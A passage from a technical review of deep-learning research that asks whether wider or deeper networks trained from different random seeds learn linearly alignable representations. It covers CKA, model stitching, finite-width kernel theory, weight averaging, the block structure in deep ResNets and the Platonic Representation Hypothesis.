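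The experiment controls for the chance level quite well. Morcos and colleagues drew 128 channels at random from every network, the full width of the narrowest, so every comparison used the same number of channels. They also averaged each channel over its positions in the image. If they used all 50,000 training images, the ratio of channels to images was below 0.003 throughout. They point out that the sampling should, if anything, work against their finding, because it discards most of a wide layer.

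The experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of accuracy, because test accuracy and PWCCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 across the networks. Morcos and colleagues also measured the layer closest to the output, where accuracy has the most direct influence on the features. Given the correlation, they suggest using the distance to predict test accuracy without a validation set.

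The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be another confound. The experiments appear to have used the same rate at every width, but a given rate can change the features of wide and narrow networks by different amounts. In a separate experiment with 200 networks of identical shape, the solutions fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with linear CKA. They gave every convolutional layer of a small network the same number of channels, trained ten seeds at each width, and compared the networks on the CIFAR-10 test images. CKA approached 1 as width increased, and it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. They did not match accuracy or subtract a chance level. Early layers have the most positions per channel, so if each position counted as a separate unit, chance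 similarity could also make CKA level off first there. Early layers are probably more alike anyway, since Li and colleagues found the best unit-by-unit matches in them.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched together pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, including ResNet-18s at half, normal and double width. At every layer, the stitched network's error stayed within about three percentage points of the original networks' error. Because even the half-width networks stitched together this well, the test could show little benefit from greater width.

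They then stitched together networks of 0.25, 1 and 2 times the normal width. A wider network's lower layers improved a narrower network, but not the reverse. The wider networks were also more accurate. This extends what Lenc and Vedaldi found when they joined AlexNet to larger networks. Neither result shows whether two wide networks match each other.

CKA between the 0.25× and 2× networks ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 and was lowest in the early layers. Early layers therefore seem to match well between networks of the same width but less well when one is eight times as wide as the other. Stitching showed little of this difference. However, Bansal and colleagues also found that they could stitch the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one with little loss of accuracy, so a successful stitch at that depth is weak evidence of shared learned features.

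Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together pairs of ResNet-20s of equal width, from one to four times the standard width. They trained each stitch to reproduce the upper network's outputs, then divided the hybrid's accuracy by the upper network's. This relative accuracy was very high at the standard width and rose clearly as the networks widened.

The original networks' accuracies were 91.95%, 93.97%, 94.59% and 94.77%, so the comparison across widths doesn't hold accuracy constant, although the two widest networks differ by only 0.18 points. The stitch also grows with width, from 4,096 weights in the last stage at the standard width to 65,536 at four times that width. The chance level of CKA doesn't apply to stitching, but a larger stitch trained on the task could do more of the task itself. Stitching from an untrained network at each width would show how much of the trend the stitch's size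 explains.

### Autoencoders with larger codes

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short vector, called its latent code, and rebuilds the input from it. Lähner and Moeller (2023), in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, trained autoencoders on the MNIST handwritten digits with codes of 2 to 150 numbers. They encoded test images with one network, converted the codes with a fitted map, and decoded them with a second, separately trained network. The baseline is the error when a network decodes its own codes.

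| Code size | Baseline error | Error after a linear map | Increase | Error after a rigid map | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.795 | 23% | 0.899 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 6.8% | 0.704 | 37% |
| 30 | 0.483 | 0.492 | 1.9% | 0.535 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 1.9% | 0.536 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.6% | 0.508 | 7.4% |
| 150 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.4% | 0.487 | 3.2% |

A rigid map, which can only rotate, reflect and shift the codes, does worse than the linear map at every size. The linear map's penalty falls from 23% to 0.4% as size increases. The baseline error also falls by about 27%, so the small and large autoencoders are not equally good. From size 50 to size 150, however, the baseline improves by less than 1% while the penalty drops from 1.9% to 0.4%. The match therefore still improves when quality is nearly equal, though the differences are tiny and rest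 on three repeats.

Lähner and Moeller also tried small neural networks as nonlinear maps. At size 2, the best of these cut the penalty to 9%, which suggests that much of the linear map's failure there came from its being linear. At sizes 100 and 150, the nonlinear maps fitted the training images very well, but the linear map did better than any of them on test images.

They fitted the maps on the full training set and measured errors on new images, so the ratio of width to inputs is not a concern here. But they changed only the size of the code, so the result is weak evidence about widening every layer of a network. The score is also computed after decoding, so it can miss errors in directions the decoder barely uses, and a large code may have many such directions.

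### Why averaging over units is enough

There is an explanation for the width trend that makes no use of spare capacity. For two inputs x and x′, take the dot product of a layer's representations and divide by the width N:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) [h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + h_N(x)h_N(x′)],

where h_j is the activation of unit j. The table of these values for all pairs of inputs, which CKA compares between networks, is the layer's kernel. Each entry is an average over N units.

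Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, analyse this average during training. They scale the weights and learning rates with width using the mean-field or maximal update parameterization (µP), which lets features keep changing at any width. (With other scalings, the features of an infinitely wide network stop changing, so it learns only by reweighting the features it started with.) In the limit of infinite width, every unit in a layer behaves like an independent draw from the same distribution. That distribution depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure but not on the seed, so the average over units is the same for every seed.

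At a finite width, the average of N draws differs from its limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the variance between seeds shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If the product h_j(x)h_j(x′) has a standard deviation of 1 across units for some pair of inputs, that entry of the table typically differs between two seeds by about √(2/N), which is 0.18 with 64 units, 0.09 with 256 and 0.04 with 1,024.

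Width can have a large effect on CKA. Each network's table can be written as a part shared by all seeds plus a random part. If the two parts have equal total squared size at a width of 64, and the random parts are unrelated to each other and to the shared part, CKA between two seeds at width N is 1/(1 + 64/N). It would be 0.5 at a width of 64, 0.8 at 256, 0.94 at 1,024 and 0.98 at 4,096.

Convergence of the kernels implies linear alignment. If two layers have exactly the same dot products between all inputs, a rotation turns one representation into the other. If the dot products are only nearly the same, alignment is still guaranteed for the high-variance directions but may fail for the low-variance ones.

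Untrained networks of the same architecture also converge to a common kernel as they widen, for the same reason. The layers of pure noise in the previous section are an extreme case. In their common kernel, each input resembles only itself, and their CKA of d/(n + d) measures how closely two random tables approach that kernel. Averaging alone can therefore make CKA rise towards 1 with width, so CKA scores, like regression scores, should be compared with those of untrained networks.

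Morcos and colleagues offered an early version of this argument. If each unit is a random draw from the same distribution of functions, the CCA distance between two layers should go to zero as the number of units increases. But they always compared 128 channels, however wide the layer was, so the number of draws stayed the same and the argument can't explain their result by itself. Higher accuracy could explain it, as could a final layer that concentrates its variance in fewer directions when the network is wide. They also suggested that larger networks are more likely to contain the same well-initialised subnetwork, which is closer to an argument from capacity, but their experiment doesn't test this.

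### Testing the prediction on realistic networks

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether ordinary widths are large enough for this theory to apply. They used µP and trained mostly on data the network saw only once, which rules out memorisation as a source of differences. Their tasks included CIFAR-5m (about five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), ImageNet, and predicting text in Wikitext-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles.

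Above a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training and gave similar outputs on individual test examples. This agreement lasted for a full pass through CIFAR-5m at a width of 128, four passes through ImageNet at about 512, and one pass through Wikitext-103 at about 4,000.

The features converged as well. In the final block of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-5m, the distribution of values across units started Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian, with nearly the same shape at each width. CKA between networks rose with width. In language models, the feedforward layers' kernels and the attention patterns (which record how much each word draws on each other word) approached those of the widest model. The loss curves on CIFAR-5m nearly coincide from a width of 128, so differences in accuracy probably explain little of any further convergence beyond that width. The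 CIFAR-5m convergence is therefore better evidence for claim (a) than the earlier classifier experiments, although it supports the averaging explanation at least as much as the spare-capacity one.

The theory has clear limits. Finite width adds random variation between seeds, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. But Vyas and colleagues found that an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also differ systematically from wide ones. Vyas and colleagues call this difference the bias of narrower width, and on harder tasks it was much larger than the random variation.

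Kornblith and colleagues' results also suggest that widening a network changes which features it learns, in addition to making them more repeatable. They found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest. If narrow networks differed from wide ones only by random noise, a narrow network would resemble the widest network more than it resembles another narrow one, because only one of the two networks being compared would be noisy. In the calculation above, two narrow networks with a CKA of 0.81 would each have a CKA of 0.9 with a very wide one.

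Late in training, the rate of convergence also differs from what the simple theory predicts. Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula C·N^(−β) + D. The fit was excellent, but the exponent β varied between tasks and was far from the predicted value of 1.

Convergence was worse when networks were trained repeatedly on the same examples. With 200,000 CIFAR-5m images, performance on the training set did not converge at any width tested, although test performance did. With 50,000 images and half the labels wrong, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Most studies of seeds on CIFAR-10 train for many passes over 50,000 images, which is where the theory is least reliable.

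Bordelon and Pehlevan's own tests are consistent with this. In 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 trained on a single example, the squared deviations from the infinite-width prediction scaled as 1/N. In a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, wider networks trained faster, even after averaging over seeds, and the correction stopped being proportional to 1/N below a width of about 100. In a simple linear model, the variance of the network's predictions on its training examples grew roughly as P/N, where P is the number of examples. A network would then need to be wide relative to its dataset before different seeds give similar predictions, as the capacity explanation also predicts.

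### Why the same theory is less favourable to depth

Each layer computes its features from those of the layer before. Its kernel therefore inherits the earlier layer's random error and adds a new one, because it too is an average over a finite number of units. If v_ℓ is the variance between seeds at layer ℓ, and each layer passes on its input's error without shrinking or enlarging it, then

v_{ℓ+1} = v_ℓ + c/N,

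where c is a constant that depends on the network. After L layers the variance is cL/N. With c = 1 and 1,000 units per layer, it is 0.01 after ten layers and 0.1 after a hundred. On this account, a network twice as deep has to be twice as wide for its seeds to agree equally well.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) derive this dependence on L/N in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* for fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. Hanin and Nica (2019) study a related kernel in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*. This kernel determines how a training step on one input changes the output for another. They prove that in fully connected ReLU networks the kernel remains random at the start of training unless depth is small compared with width, and that its fluctuations grow exponentially with the ratio of depth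 to width.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, may be more sensitive. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites work in which deviations accumulate once the number of steps is comparable to the square root of the width. At a width of 1,000, about 30 steps could be enough to matter.

These results mostly describe networks before training. Bordelon and Pehlevan analyzed a trained linear network of depth four and found that variance still accumulates from layer to layer. Stronger feature learning widened the gap between layers, but it also strengthened the kernels, so the signal grew relative to the noise.

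Architecture can remove the effect. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) shows that multiplying each block's contribution by 1/√L makes the variance settle to a limit as depth increases. The new errors are then small enough to average out over the layers. Most convolutional networks are also much wider than they are deep, which keeps L/N small. The theory thus predicts that greater depth at a fixed width makes plain networks less alike but has little such effect on suitably scaled residual networks. This prediction is a reason to doubt claim (b).

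### Averaging the weights of two networks

A stricter test allows only a reordering of units between the networks, rather than any linear map. It reorders the units of network B to match those of network A as closely as possible, averages the corresponding weights, and measures the loss of the resulting network. The barrier is the amount by which the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If there is no barrier, the averaged network works about as well as the originals.

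Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most networks trained in the usual way have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. They found that without reordering, the barrier first rises with width and then falls in very wide networks, and that it grows with depth.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) found good reorderings much more efficiently. It averaged two ResNet-20s trained independently on CIFAR-10 without a loss barrier, but only when the networks were 32 times wider than usual. At ordinary widths, a substantial barrier remained. The paper varied width at a fixed depth, so this result does not show the effect of depth by itself.

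Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* that when two networks' weights can be averaged without a barrier, the averaged network's features at nearly every layer are close to the average of the two networks' features, apart from an overall scale. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. It doesn't by itself show that one network's features predict the other's, and their experiments don't isolate the effect of width or depth.

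The averaging theory gives a plausible reason why so much width is needed. If the units of both networks are drawn from the same distribution, each unit has more possible partners in a wider network, and the best one is closer. But if units vary in k independent ways, the typical gap between partners shrinks only like N^(−1/k), where N is the number of units. With k = 10, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many units, whereas halving the error in the kernel takes four times as many.

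Depth probably makes the problem worse, because averaging imperfectly matched units weakens the signal. If two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, their average has only 80% of that variance. The next layer receives this weaker input and then averages imperfectly matched units of its own.

Two networks can have a large barrier between them and still align perfectly under a linear map. They can encode the same information in rotated coordinates, like the five and six face filters in Li and colleagues' example, without any good one-to-one matching between their units.

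## What happens to the match as networks get deeper

Most of the evidence that larger networks match better comes from widening them, and it may not carry over to depth. The averaging theory predicts that plain networks of a fixed width match less well as they get deeper, because random differences between seeds build up from layer to layer. Similarly, in the main experiments on depth, which used image classifiers, many layers of very deep networks differed sharply between seeds under CKA, while shallower networks with almost the same accuracy agreed. A later study traced this to a small group of images that dominate the CKA score, so a fitted linear map might still match the layers well.

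### Which layers to compare

When two networks have the same architecture, layer 7 of one has an obvious partner in layer 7 of the other, but there is no obvious way to pair the layers of a 20-layer network with those of a 100-layer network. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) points out that layer numbers and sizes aren't enough to match layers, because a layer's representation depends on all the computation before it. A study that only compares seeds of the same depth has a milder version of the problem, because it must still decide which layer of the 20-layer pair to compare with which layer of the 100-layer pair.

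The simplest rule for matching layers between networks is to pair those at the same relative depth, so that layer 10 of 20 is paired with layer 50 of 100. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses this rule when fitting linear maps from small language models to large ones. The best support for it comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), which compared every layer of each of 24 language models with every layer of the others, using nearest-neighbour overlap on 2,048 web texts. For every pair of models, early layers were most similar to early layers and late layers to late ones.

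The rule that layers match at equal relative depth is only approximate. For one text in Wolfram and Schein's sample, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 share 6. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma 42, so the later pair is 94% and 95% of the way through, but the earlier pair is 31% and 48% of the way through. Equal relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture.

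Another option is to take whichever layer scores highest, but searching over many layers inflates the score. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) lists other drawbacks. The pairing depends on which network you start from, several layers can be matched to the same partner while others are left without one, and a wide layer can look similar to every other layer because it has enough dimensions to fit any of them.

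Kornblith and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network from ten seeds and checked whether each layer's best match in another seed was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and PWCCA 11.1%. The low regression figure is weak evidence against linear maps, because they scored each regression on the images used to fit it, which favours whichever layer has the most units. Direct matching did much better in Balogh and Jelasity's similar test on ResNets.

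The third option is to let one layer correspond to several. Shah and Khosla give each network a total weight of 1, divided equally among its layers, and distribute the weight of one network's layers across the other's so that the units match as well as possible overall. If the networks have 20 and 100 layers, each layer of the first has weight 1/20 and each layer of the second can take only 1/100, so each layer of the first must be matched to at least five layers of the second. These layers don't have to be adjacent, but in language models from the Llama and Qwen families they mostly were.

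They then reconstructed each layer from its assigned partners and tested the reconstructions on held-out prompts. Across six pairs of models, the mean correlation with the real activations ranged from 0.38 to 0.56, and it always beat the best single match. But a control that shuffled the layer assignments also beat the best single match in four of the six pairs, so much of the gain seems to come from combining several layers, regardless of which ones. The method also matches individual units, so it doesn't show how well a general linear map would do.

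Pairing layers by relative depth is useful for testing claim (b) because researchers can fix the pairs before seeing any scores. Errors in the pairing matter less if researchers report the match at every relative depth instead of choosing one.

Comparing later layers is also different from comparing deeper networks. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then used the receiving model's output layer to generate answers from the mapped states. The maps worked only near the top of the networks. Because both networks had a fixed depth, this doesn't show whether adding layers would improve the match. The advantage of later layers isn't general either, since Li and colleagues found the best matches between image classifiers in the earliest layers.

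### Repeating the layers of a plain network

For their depth experiment, Kornblith and colleagues took a ten-layer convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times, keeping the numbers of channels the same. The original network had a mean accuracy of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, and the deeper networks had mean accuracies of 94.8% (18 layers), 93.7% (34 layers) and 91.3% (66 layers).

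In CKA comparisons of networks of different depths, early layers still matched early layers, late layers still matched late ones, and the added layers fell in between. Wolfram and Schein later saw the same ordering in language models.

In the 66-layer network, however, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether these layers were useful, Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's features. Accuracy climbed from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the 66-layer network it stopped rising less than halfway through, so the remaining layers were not making the classes any easier to separate. A 62-layer ResNet did not have this problem, which suggests that the cause was the difficulty of training a very deep plain network.

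None of this tests claim (b), which is about whether two deep networks trained from different seeds match better than two shallow ones. Comparing networks from different seeds at each depth would have isolated the effect of depth quite well, because the 10-layer and 34-layer networks have the same width and differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points. Kornblith and colleagues did not report that comparison.

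### The block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared ResNets trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten seeds for each architecture. In one series they kept the standard width and raised the depth from 32 layers to 164, or to 224 on CIFAR-100. In another they widened networks of 14 to 38 layers by up to ten times. They used a debiased form of linear CKA, so the rise in the chance level with width is not a concern.

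As networks grew in either direction, a long run of consecutive layers became nearly identical, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Nguyen and colleagues named this the block structure. They traced it to the first principal component, the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component of one layer, and let uᵢ list that component's values on all the inputs, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for another layer. Then

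CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢλᵢ²) √(Σⱼμⱼ²)).

If λ₁ and μ₁ are much larger than the rest, CKA is close to (u₁·v₁)², so it compares just one direction in each layer. Inside the block, the first component accounts for most of the variance and stays nearly the same from layer to layer, so the score is close to 1. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component, the block almost disappeared.

The layers in the block still apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, but they contribute little to the task. Linear classifiers trained on each layer in the block barely improved from one layer to the next, and deleting residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy.

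The block structure goes with spare capacity, not with size alone. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the training data, it appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, it appeared only in deeper networks than on CIFAR-10. Networks with the block structure are therefore a good place to test whether spare capacity makes different networks' features more alike.

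The comparison between seeds, however, is evidence against claim (a) as well as claim (b), if CKA is the measure. For ResNet-38 at the standard width, which has no block structure, a map of CKA between the layers of two seeds looked much like a map of CKA within one network. In the deeper and wider networks, layers outside the block still resembled their counterparts in other seeds to some degree, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar across seeds.

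It also conflicts with the earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as networks get wider. This is probably because they widened a network of only about ten layers, which may never have developed a block. Nguyen and colleagues report blocks in wide networks, including some with 26 and 38 layers.

### Depth at nearly equal accuracy

Differences in accuracy don't explain when the block structure appears. The table takes accuracies from the first study, and the presence or absence of a block from both that study and a follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022).

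| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Block structure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 93.8% | No |
| ResNet-44 | 94.0% | No |
| ResNet-110 | 94.3% | Yes |
| ResNet-164 | 94.4% | Yes |
| ResNet-38, 2 times wider | 95.1% | No |
| ResNet-38, 10 times wider | 95.7% | Yes |

Increasing depth from 44 layers to 110 raises accuracy by 0.3 points and produces a block structure. The deep networks whose features don't match between seeds are therefore about as accurate as the shallow ones whose features do. They are less accurate than a ResNet-38 with doubled width, which gains 1.3 points over the standard ResNet-38 without developing a block structure.

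Nguyen and colleagues also compared wide networks with deep ones that had similar test accuracy. Where neither network had a block structure, layers at the same relative depth were similar. Layers inside a block structure were unlike any layer in the other network. These results are presented as a map of CKA scores without summary numbers. They show that a wide network can resemble a deep one, but they do not test claim (b), which is about whether two deep networks resemble each other more than two shallow ones do.

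Networks with the same average accuracy can also make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-62s and 200 double-width ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10, with mean accuracies of 94.09% and 94.08%. The two groups differed much more in how often they classified particular images correctly than two groups with the same architecture did.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet after deepening or widening one stage of a ResNet-50. The deeper networks averaged 78.00% and the wider ones 77.97%, but their accuracies differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would give about 50. The gaps were small. The wide networks were 0.3 points better on buildings and landforms, and the deep ones 0.3 points better on consumer goods. (ImageNet appears only in this part of the study, so the block structure results come from the small images of the CIFAR datasets.)

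Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy without computing the same function. This can happen even when they share an architecture. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy but disagreed on about 3% of predictions, and their internal representations remained different.

### A different measure, and a few unusual images

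Nguyen and colleagues found block structure in both wider and deeper networks. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, could reproduce only the effect of depth. For each layer, they expressed every image's activations as a weighted sum of the activations of a few other images. The weights form a graph linking related images. Saini and colleagues then used CKA to compare the graphs of different layers.

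In a 64-layer ResNet, the graphs showed the same three blocks at 2, 6 and 10 times the standard width. In plain VGG networks, the blocks grew more prominent as depth rose from 11 to 29 layers. They also grew more prominent in a 36-layer ResNet trained on only 5% of the data.

Both results call for caution. The 29-layer VGG reached only 62% accuracy, against 94% for the 16-layer one. Saini and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but plain networks of that depth are also hard to train, so its blocks may result from failed training, though blocks were already forming in the more accurate 16-layer network. In the width result, the three blocks may be the three stages of the ResNet, since Kornblith and colleagues found that layers in the same stage resemble each other even in an ordinary ResNet. If so, the method may be detecting something other than what Nguyen and colleagues saw. Saini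 and colleagues also compared layers only within single networks, so their study neither supports nor contradicts the finding that networks trained from different seeds differ.

The 2022 follow-up does address the disagreement between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues looked at which images produced the first principal component inside the block. A few images had values on it orders of magnitude above the median. These "dominant datapoints" looked alike within each network. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect. The pattern was reversed in the second network.

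Excluding the 10% most dominant images removed the block structure in all three ResNet-164s examined, and in one of them excluding 1% was enough. This explains how layers inside one network can be nearly identical by CKA and still look unrelated to the same layers in a network trained from another seed. The score mostly reflects which images have extreme activations, and those images vary from seed to seed.

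CKA with other kernels still responded to the dominant images, but linear CKA showed the strongest blocks. Varying the colours of the training images, using smaller training batches, and starting from a network trained on another task also reduced the block.

In the most informative experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty that applied whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of the layer's variance. The block structure disappeared, and networks trained from different seeds became more similar. Accuracy went from 94.4% to 94.5% for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for ResNet-224 on CIFAR-100.

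So a network can be very deep without developing a block, and depth doesn't inevitably make networks trained from different seeds differ. But the penalty also affects the score directly, because CKA gives so much weight to the component that the penalty shrinks. Some of the rise in CKA may therefore have happened without the remaining features becoming more similar.

### Would a linear map be affected?

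Claim (b) concerns fitted linear maps, and a linear regression does not weight the components as CKA does. With μⱼ again standing for the variance along each principal component of the network being predicted, the formula of Kornblith and colleagues for the regression score is equivalent to

R² = Σⱼ μⱼrⱼ² / Σⱼ μⱼ,

where rⱼ² is the share of component j that the other network's units can predict. Only the variances of the target network appear in the formula, so a huge component in the predicting network doesn't lower the score. The target's variances also enter as they are, whereas in CKA a component that both networks share counts by the product of its two variances.

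In a constructed example, a layer has ten ordinary directions, each with variance 0.1, and two seeds share all ten exactly. Each seed also has one dominant direction, whose value is 20 for 2% of images (the dominant images) and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 20² = 7.84, or 89% of the layer's total. The dominant images have blue backgrounds in seed A and white ones in seed B, and no image is dominant in both. For simplicity, the dominant directions are uncorrelated with the ordinary ones.

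| Comparison of seed A with seed B | CKA | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All images; A has no linear information about B's white images | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| All images; A also marks B's white images in a very faint direction | 0.002 | 1 |
| Excluding both sets of dominant images | 1 | 1 |

The two seeds agree on ten of their eleven directions, and CKA is almost zero. Regression also gives a low score in the first row, because A cannot predict the component that makes up most of B's variance. In the second row, the regression can multiply A's faint direction by a large number and recover B exactly. CKA hardly registers that direction. (The R² values assume enough data to fit the map well.)

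Whether real networks look more like the first row or the second is an open question. Background colour is simple, so a network trained from another seed could easily retain it somewhere in its features. But B's dominant component is close to zero for most images and very large for a few, and a linear function of brightness can't reproduce that jump. The later layers of a ten-class classifier may also have discarded background colour if it doesn't help with the task.

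Regression also has practical weaknesses here. The usual penalty on large weights makes it harder to amplify a faint direction. With 1,000 test images, 20 dominant ones would determine most of the score in the example. Averaging R² over units instead of pooling the variance wouldn't help if every unit carries the dominant component. Researchers could address most of these problems by reporting R² both with and without the dominant images, or separately for each principal component.

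### What nobody has tested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary depth at matched accuracy and measure how well a linear map between networks trained from different seeds predicts new activations. In the closest study, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. They reasoned that if the deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's activations should predict only some of the deeper model's layers well.

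The maps fitted best between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations. This agrees with what Kornblith and colleagues found when they repeated the layers of an image classifier, although the two studies used very different networks.

Their result doesn't settle claim (b), because they compared a small model with a large one. Two 14B models trained from different seeds might match each other better or worse than two 1.5B models do. The models they compared differ in width and ability as well as depth, and there is only one pair. The error measure is also a problem, because it divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the activations without first subtracting their mean. A map that predicts little beyond the mean can therefore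 score well if the mean is large.

The ordering by relative depth may not appear in every regression either. Shah and Khosla found no clear ordering when they used linear prediction between pairs of layers in other language models. However, they averaged the activations over each prompt and fitted on only about 2,000 prompts, which may be too few for layers with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 units.

The match is fairly easy to measure in image classifiers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) trained the same network from three random seeds on CIFAR-10, fitted a rotation between their final hidden layers on half of the test images, and evaluated it on the other half. The rotation raised the average correlation between corresponding units from 0.005 to 0.902. Linear CKA for the same layers was 0.924.

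Repeating this at several depths would test claim (b) directly. The ResNets with 44 to 164 layers that Nguyen and colleagues trained would be suitable, since they have the same width and their accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other. The test would need to fit a general linear map as well as a rotation, compute scores at several relative depths with and without the dominant images, and run the same regressions between untrained networks of each depth.

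## The capacity explanation, premise by premise

The best-known argument that larger networks should match each other comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They propose that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. Capacity is one of three reasons they give for this convergence.

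### Three arguments and one experiment

The capacity hypothesis starts from the assumption that one representation is best for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks learn different representations instead. Two large networks can express it, or come close, so they learn similar ones.

The multitask argument is that fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for two, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a large network can still fit the same data in many ways, including complicated ones that no other network would share. To address this, they add the simplicity argument, suggesting that training favours simple fits and that this bias is stronger in bigger networks.

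Their experiment on image networks compared 78 models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. They also fitted linear classifiers to each model's features for the 19 tasks in the VTAB benchmark. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than models that solved few were.

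The experiment groups the models by competence, so it doesn't test size. Forty-nine of the models are ResNet-18s, all the same size and trained with the same method, but each on a different set of images, some of them synthetic. Another 12 are ResNet-50s. The remaining 17 are vision transformers that range from tiny to giant, but they also differ in training objective and data. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs will probably solve more tasks than one of the same capacity trained on synthetic patterns, and will also resemble other networks trained on photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment, because the features being compared depend on the data as well as the model.

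Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* later found that, for vision and language models, the trend in neighbour overlap survives correction for chance, but most of the trend in global similarity doesn't. Neither result tests a fitted linear map.

To support claim (a), that larger networks are more linearly alignable, the capacity argument needs four premises:

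1. A good solution exists that all the networks could share.
2. Larger networks can come closer to it.
3. Training finds it.
4. Networks that compute nearly the same function have linearly related features.

### A shared solution, and which networks can reach it

For the first premise, Huh and colleagues work out an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur together from pairs drawn at random. Its best possible features f satisfy

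f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together and c is a constant. If two observations occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Any two networks that reach this optimum have the same dot products after centring, so a rotation turns one network's features into the other's.

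The result assumes discrete events, observations that lose no information, and probabilities that vary smoothly enough. It also assumes the layer has enough units. The dot products of d-dimensional vectors form a table of rank at most d, so a narrow layer may be unable to reach the optimum.

Huh and colleagues accept that networks built for narrow purposes may not converge, since shortcuts unrelated to the wider world may work better for them. But this matters little for two networks trained from different seeds on the same data with the same loss, because the best possible output is the same for both by definition. For a classifier, that output is the true probability of each label given the input. The first premise therefore holds for outputs, although a shared best output does not guarantee shared features.

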